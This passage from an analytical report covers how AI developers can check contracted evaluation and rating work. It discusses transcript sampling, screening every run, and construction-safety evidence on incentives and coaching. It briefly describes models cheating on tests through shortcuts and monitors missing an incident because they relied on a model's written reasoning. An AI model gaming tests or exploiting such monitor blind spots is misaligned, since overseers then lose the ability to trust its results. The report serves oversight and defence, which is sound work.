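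If a reviewer reads a random fraction *f* of the runs and always recognises a bad one, the chance of finding at least one of *k* bad runs is approximately:

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^k$$

With six bad runs, this gives:

| Share of runs read | Number of runs read | Chance of finding at least one bad run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 6% |
| 10% | 14,101 | 47% |
| 39% | about 55,000 | 95% |

Reading 55,000 transcripts at ten minutes each would take more than four people working full-time for a year. Ten minutes may be too short, since many transcripts are equivalent to dozens of pages.

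A reviewer can find one bad run and still miss other incidents. Four of the six bad runs belonged to one incident, and the other two incidents had one run each. A reviewer who read 39% of the runs would have about a 13% chance of finding all three incidents.

A small sample with no bad runs is weak evidence that the full set has none. If a reviewer reads 1% of the runs and finds nothing wrong, the full set could still contain nearly 300 bad runs, because a 1% sample would miss all of them about 5% of the time.

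Samples are much better for finding common faults. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 test transcripts that found problems such as refusals and faulty use of software tools. If a model fails a hacking test because its tools break, the developer may conclude that it cannot hack. If such a fault affects 2% of runs, someone who reads 200 transcripts has a 98% chance of seeing it at least once.

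### When to screen every run

For rare and serious events, software should screen every run and people should read what it flags. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's second, wider search for incidents began with a check for simple signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed the roughly 2% of transcripts that had them.

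Other faults are less obvious. A model may cheat by finding a shortcut to the right answer, which makes it seem more capable than it is. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses AI reviewers to check for cheating by scoring each transcript against a rubric. The rubric lists the known ways to cheat on a particular test, with examples of what does and doesn't count, and has an "other" category for anything new.

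Suppose a screen catches 80% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If six of 141,006 runs were bad, the screen would on average catch about five of them and raise 1,410 false alarms. At ten minutes each, people could read those false alarms in 235 hours, compared with more than 9,000 hours for the 39% sample.

But that calculation assumes the screen's misses are independent. If all six runs look harmless for the same reason, the screen may miss all of them. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident in this way because they relied on the model's written reasoning.

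Screening can also miss an incident because the transcript was never included. Anthropic's first search used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked the set that contained the fourth incident. A developer can guard against this by comparing the number of runs on the vendor's invoice with the number of transcripts it has received.

The developer then needs to know how much the screen misses. Anthropic's larger scan found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but a screen that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. A harder test would be to plant several dozen made-up bad runs of different kinds and count how many the screen flags. People should also read a random sample of the runs it did not flag, to look for common faults that nobody thought to plant.

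### Measures that reduced injuries

Checks catch mistakes after they happen. Evidence on how to prevent mistakes comes mostly from building sites, where many contractors and subcontractors work side by side. The strongest studies are randomised trials, in which researchers assign a new measure to some sites at random. Before-and-after studies are weaker, especially without a comparison group, because something else may have changed at the same time. The weakest studies only compare sites that already do things differently.

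*Interventions to reduce injuries in construction workers* is a 2018 review by Van der Molen and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews health research. They looked for all three of the stronger kinds of study and found 17 studies that measured injuries, none of them randomised. They rated all the evidence as very low quality.

| Measure | Studies | Effect on injuries |
|---|---|---|
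| New or changed regulations | 9 | Inconsistent, with no clear effect overall |
| Safety inspections | 1 | No clear effect |
| Safety training | 2 | No significant reduction |
| Occupational health services | 1 | No reduction |
| Regional safety campaign | 1 | No reduction |
| Safety campaign within a company | 1 | An immediate and a lasting reduction |
| Company drug-free workplace programme | 1 | 7.6 fewer per 100 person-years in the following year, and 2.0 fewer in later years |
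| Subsidies for safer scaffolding | 1 | Falls went from 3.89 times the comparison group's rate to 0.93 times |

Even the apparent successes are doubtful. The firms that received scaffolding subsidies began with an unusually high rate of falls, which would probably have dropped somewhat anyway. The 95% confidence interval for the final ratio is also wide, from 0.30 to 2.91. A drug-free workplace programme could make workers hide injuries if they expect a drug test after reporting one.

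The disappointing results are also uncertain. The single study of inspections was too imprecise to rule out either a large benefit or harm, so it does not justify stopping them.

Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022) had more evidence to draw on in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* because they covered every industry. They reviewed 100 studies, 16 of them randomised, and rated about a third as high quality. Changes to equipment and surroundings prevented injuries more effectively than other approaches, particularly when workers did not have to decide whether to use them. For example, a guard built into a machine protects someone who has forgotten the training.

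Measures aimed at a whole group or organisation worked better than attempts to change individuals' behaviour. Enforcing safety rules had small but fairly consistent effects. Training alone was ineffective, although Dyreborg and colleagues warn that this does not make it unnecessary. Attempts to improve safety climate had modest effects, at least in the short term.

This evidence is a stronger basis for choosing measures than the construction review, but it covers both employees and contractors and does not show whether the measures work equally well for each group.

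### Rewarding safe sites and coaching foremen

The randomised trial closest to a client's problem measured safety climate rather than injuries. In *Improving safety climate through a communication and recognition program for construction*, Sparer, Catalano and colleagues (2016) tested a programme called B-SAFE on eight building sites around Boston. They matched the sites in pairs by owner or main contractor and randomly chose one in each pair to get the programme.

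At the four B-SAFE sites, a safety manager inspected the work every week and recorded both safe and unsafe conditions. Posters showed the percentage of safe observations for the site and for each subcontractor, and foremen received detailed findings. If the whole site beat its monthly target of around 95%, everyone got a catered lunch and a chance to win a prize such as a parking pass.

The researchers surveyed 615 workers before and after. On a 50-point scale, safety climate scores rose by 0.5 points at the B-SAFE sites and fell by 0.8 at the others. After adjusting for differences between workers, the researchers estimated a small effect of 1.64 points, about a quarter of the typical spread between individual workers' scores.

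With only eight sites, chance could have produced much of the difference. The B-SAFE sites were also larger, with younger and less experienced workers. Still, the B-SAFE site did better than its partner in all four pairs, which would happen only one time in 16 if the programme had no effect. The trial was too small to show whether injuries fell.

The result also leaves out the workers who most resemble short-term data workers. Sparer and colleagues could resurvey only workers who stayed for more than 30 days, and about half of the workers on such sites leave sooner. But the programme was cheap for a site that already pays for regular inspections, at about $3,055 for five months plus an hour of staff time a week.

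EU-OSHA's *Improving construction site safety through safety communication of foremen* describes a Danish trial that tried to get foremen to talk about safety more often. Researchers coached four foremen every two weeks for 16 weeks and used three others for comparison. Each week, the researchers asked workers about their latest conversation with their foreman. They told each coached foreman what share of those conversations had touched on safety.

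At the start, workers said safety came up in only 6% to 16% of conversations. The share rose sharply in one of the two coached groups and less clearly in the other. Researchers also inspected scaffolding, railings and other conditions, and the proportion that met safety requirements rose by 7% in one coached group and 12% in the other. The comparison groups showed no significant change. Safety climate improved in only one coached group, on one of seven measures.

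Foremen did not talk less about production or quality as a result, which would reassure a vendor worried about its deadlines. But seven foremen is a very small number, and the trial did not measure injuries or test whether the method works elsewhere. EU-OSHA's claim that better communication "will always improve safety" goes far beyond this evidence.

Evidence from other industries offers some support. Schwatka et al. (2019) describe an earlier programme of this type that was followed by lower injury rates, more talk about safety and greater use of ear plugs. *Foremen's intervention to prevent falls and increase safety communication* (2016) reports on an eight-hour course for 84 house-building foremen. Foremen and their crews gave higher ratings for knowledge, behaviour and communication afterwards, and the improvement lasted six months. But these were survey ratings, and the paper reports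 only a before-and-after comparison.

### What clients did on safer projects

Studies of clients use the weakest design but address contractors most directly. Huang and Hinze (2006), in *Owner’s Role in Construction Safety*, interviewed clients' representatives about large construction projects and compared injury rates on 59 of them. The median rate was lower on projects where the client was more involved:

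| What the client did | Injuries per 100 full-time workers where it did this | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Included contractors' injuries in its own figures | 1.19 | 1.88 |
| Monitored near misses | 1.22 | 2.18 |
| Checked that workers understood their safety orientation | 1.20 | 2.53 |
| Required approval of the contractor's key safety staff | 1.20 | 2.81 |
| Gave the contractor extra money for safety | 1.20 | 2.28 |
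| Took part in a programme to recognise safe work | 1.15 | 2.92 |

The median was 0.84 for projects where both the client and the contractor trained workers, 1.69 where only the contractor did, and 2.18 where only the client did.

Huang and Hinze found these large differences by comparing one practice at a time, without adjusting for the others. Excluding plant shutdowns, petrochemical projects had a median rate of 0.84 and manufacturing projects 2.47, and petrochemical clients were also among the most active on safety. The differences in the table may therefore partly reflect which projects were petrochemical. Most of the projects were also unusually safe. Their overall median was 1.48, compared with an average of about 7.8 for American construction.

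Some of the links could also be due to chance. Huang and Hinze asked about 17 safety requirements in contracts and found that two were significantly related to injury rates. They accepted a 10% risk of a false result on each, so they could expect one or two to pass by chance. Approval of the contractor's safety staff passed a much stricter test, so chance is a less likely explanation for that link.

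In another of their comparisons, projects that recorded more near misses than injuries had a median injury rate of 0.84, against 2.43 for the rest. This comparison is almost circular, because a project with very few injuries will easily record more near misses than injuries. It therefore does not show that reporting near misses prevents harm.

Lists of approved contractors showed no clear benefit in the same data. According to the Construction Industry Institute's *The Owners' Role in Construction Safety* (2003), projects that used such lists had an average rate of 1.88, compared with 2.26 where any contractor could bid, but the difference was not statistically significant. This result is consistent with the doubts about prequalification.

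In *A comparative analysis of safety management and safety performance*, Winge, Albrechtsen and Arnesen compared 12 projects run by Statsbygg, which builds for the Norwegian government. Half had good safety and half had poor safety, and the comparison drew on inspection reports, injury records and interviews. Eight factors, including clear responsibilities and learning from incidents, were present in nearly all of the safer projects. The three most strongly linked to safety concerned daily work: keeping the site in order, planning each risky operation, and having enough competent and supervised staff.

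Good safety planning before the work was not among the eight. Some projects were safe despite scoring poorly on it, so a developer shouldn't assume that a thorough initial plan will keep a project safe.

Winge and colleagues judged how safe each project was and how well it was managed partly from the same interviews. This is a weakness in the method, because a project leader who remembers a project as a success may describe everything about it favourably. But the researchers had good reason not to rely on injury counts alone, since they found signs that some lost-time injuries had been recorded as needing only medical treatment. They also treated a high number of reported hazards mainly as a sign that people were willing to report, not that a site was dangerous.

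### Bonuses for low incident counts

A bonus for having no incidents rewards workers both for preventing incidents and for hiding them. Suppose each of 20 raters gets $100 at the end of a month in which nobody on the team reports a serious mistake. A rater who discovers a serious mistake on the last day would lose $100 by reporting it and cost the other 19 raters $100 each.

CPWR (2016), an American centre for construction research, warns that rewards for days without recorded injuries may discourage reporting. Some construction workers told Moore and colleagues that such a bonus was one reason they had hidden an injury. Occupational Health & Safety's *Testing a Better Recognition Tool* (2013) also cites "compelling evidence" of harm from programmes that discipline workers for injuries.

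B-SAFE avoided this problem by basing rewards on the conditions inspectors saw rather than the number of injuries. One worker explained why the lunch mattered: "No sub wanted to mess up and cost the other guys". If the lunch had depended on an injury-free month, an injured worker could have kept quiet out of the same loyalty.

A developer could similarly pay a vendor a bonus for keeping every test machine off the internet or for catching most of the hidden dangerous answers. The vendor could not earn this bonus by suppressing reports. The developer's own staff should do the checking, because a vendor that checked its own work would have an incentive to rate it too highly.

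### Which measures suit AI work

Built-in protections are the most promising, because they have the best evidence and don't depend on who employs the worker. A test machine that cannot reach the internet protects outsiders even if the vendor's engineer is new or tired. If rating software shows raters a changed rule before the next conversation it applies to, a team leader doesn't have to pass it on. But software cannot decide whether an ambiguous answer is dangerous, so much of the work still depends on people's judgement.

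Those people need training, but training alone is unlikely to be enough. Developers should combine it with adequate time, hidden items and quick feedback. It is also worthwhile to monitor near misses and check that workers have understood their instructions. The evidence for these two measures from construction is weak, but they cost little and help the developer find faults.

Coaching team leaders is less certain to work. A foreman talks to a crew several times a day, while a rater working from home may hear from a team leader only after a missed target. The Danish method would be easy to copy, since the rating software could ask a few raters each day what their leader's last message was about. But nobody knows whether raters would become more accurate if leaders sent more messages about safety, or would just ignore the messages.

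AI developers are well placed to test which measures work, because raters make mistakes every day. Injuries are so rare that a trial on building sites needs a huge number of workers. Suppose a developer has 40 teams of raters and coaches the leaders of 20, chosen at random. It then hides 300 dangerous answers in each team's work and counts how many the team misses. Without coaching, teams miss 10% on average, and their true rates typically differ from that average by about 3 percentage points. If coaching cuts the average to 7%, the trial has about a three-in-four chance of detecting the improvement. With eight teams, the number of sites in the B-SAFE trial, the chance would be less than one in five.

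The developer should choose whole teams at random, not individual raters, because a coached leader talks to everyone on the team. It should also decide in advance how it will measure success. Otherwise it may check ten outcomes and report the one that happened to improve.

### Whether outside audits reach vendors

Several leading developers promised outside audits in a 2026 accord with the White House, and Illinois will require them of large developers from 2028. Both target developers, and it is unclear how far the audits will cover vendors. An auditor who examined only a developer's policies and offices could approve them and miss that a vendor's test machines were connected to the internet.

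A developer can remove that doubt by writing contracts that let its auditor inspect any vendor or subcontractor that does safety work. The auditor should be able to see the combined incident record, choose which transcripts to read, and try to reach the internet from a test machine. An auditor who only collected signed forms would learn little, since ValuJet held signed cards for safety caps that were missing.

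OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluations of a model as additional evidence about its capabilities and safeguards. They do not serve the same purpose as checks on contracted work. The firm that carries them out is also a vendor, and its work needs checking. Irregular, for example, was evaluating models for several developers when its test environments failed.

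Even if audits reach vendors, they may not reduce incidents. Dyreborg and colleagues found too little evidence to judge whether audits and certification prevent accidents at work. A developer should therefore continue its own checks between audits, and give the auditor the results of the hidden items and planted runs so the auditor can test whether those checks work.
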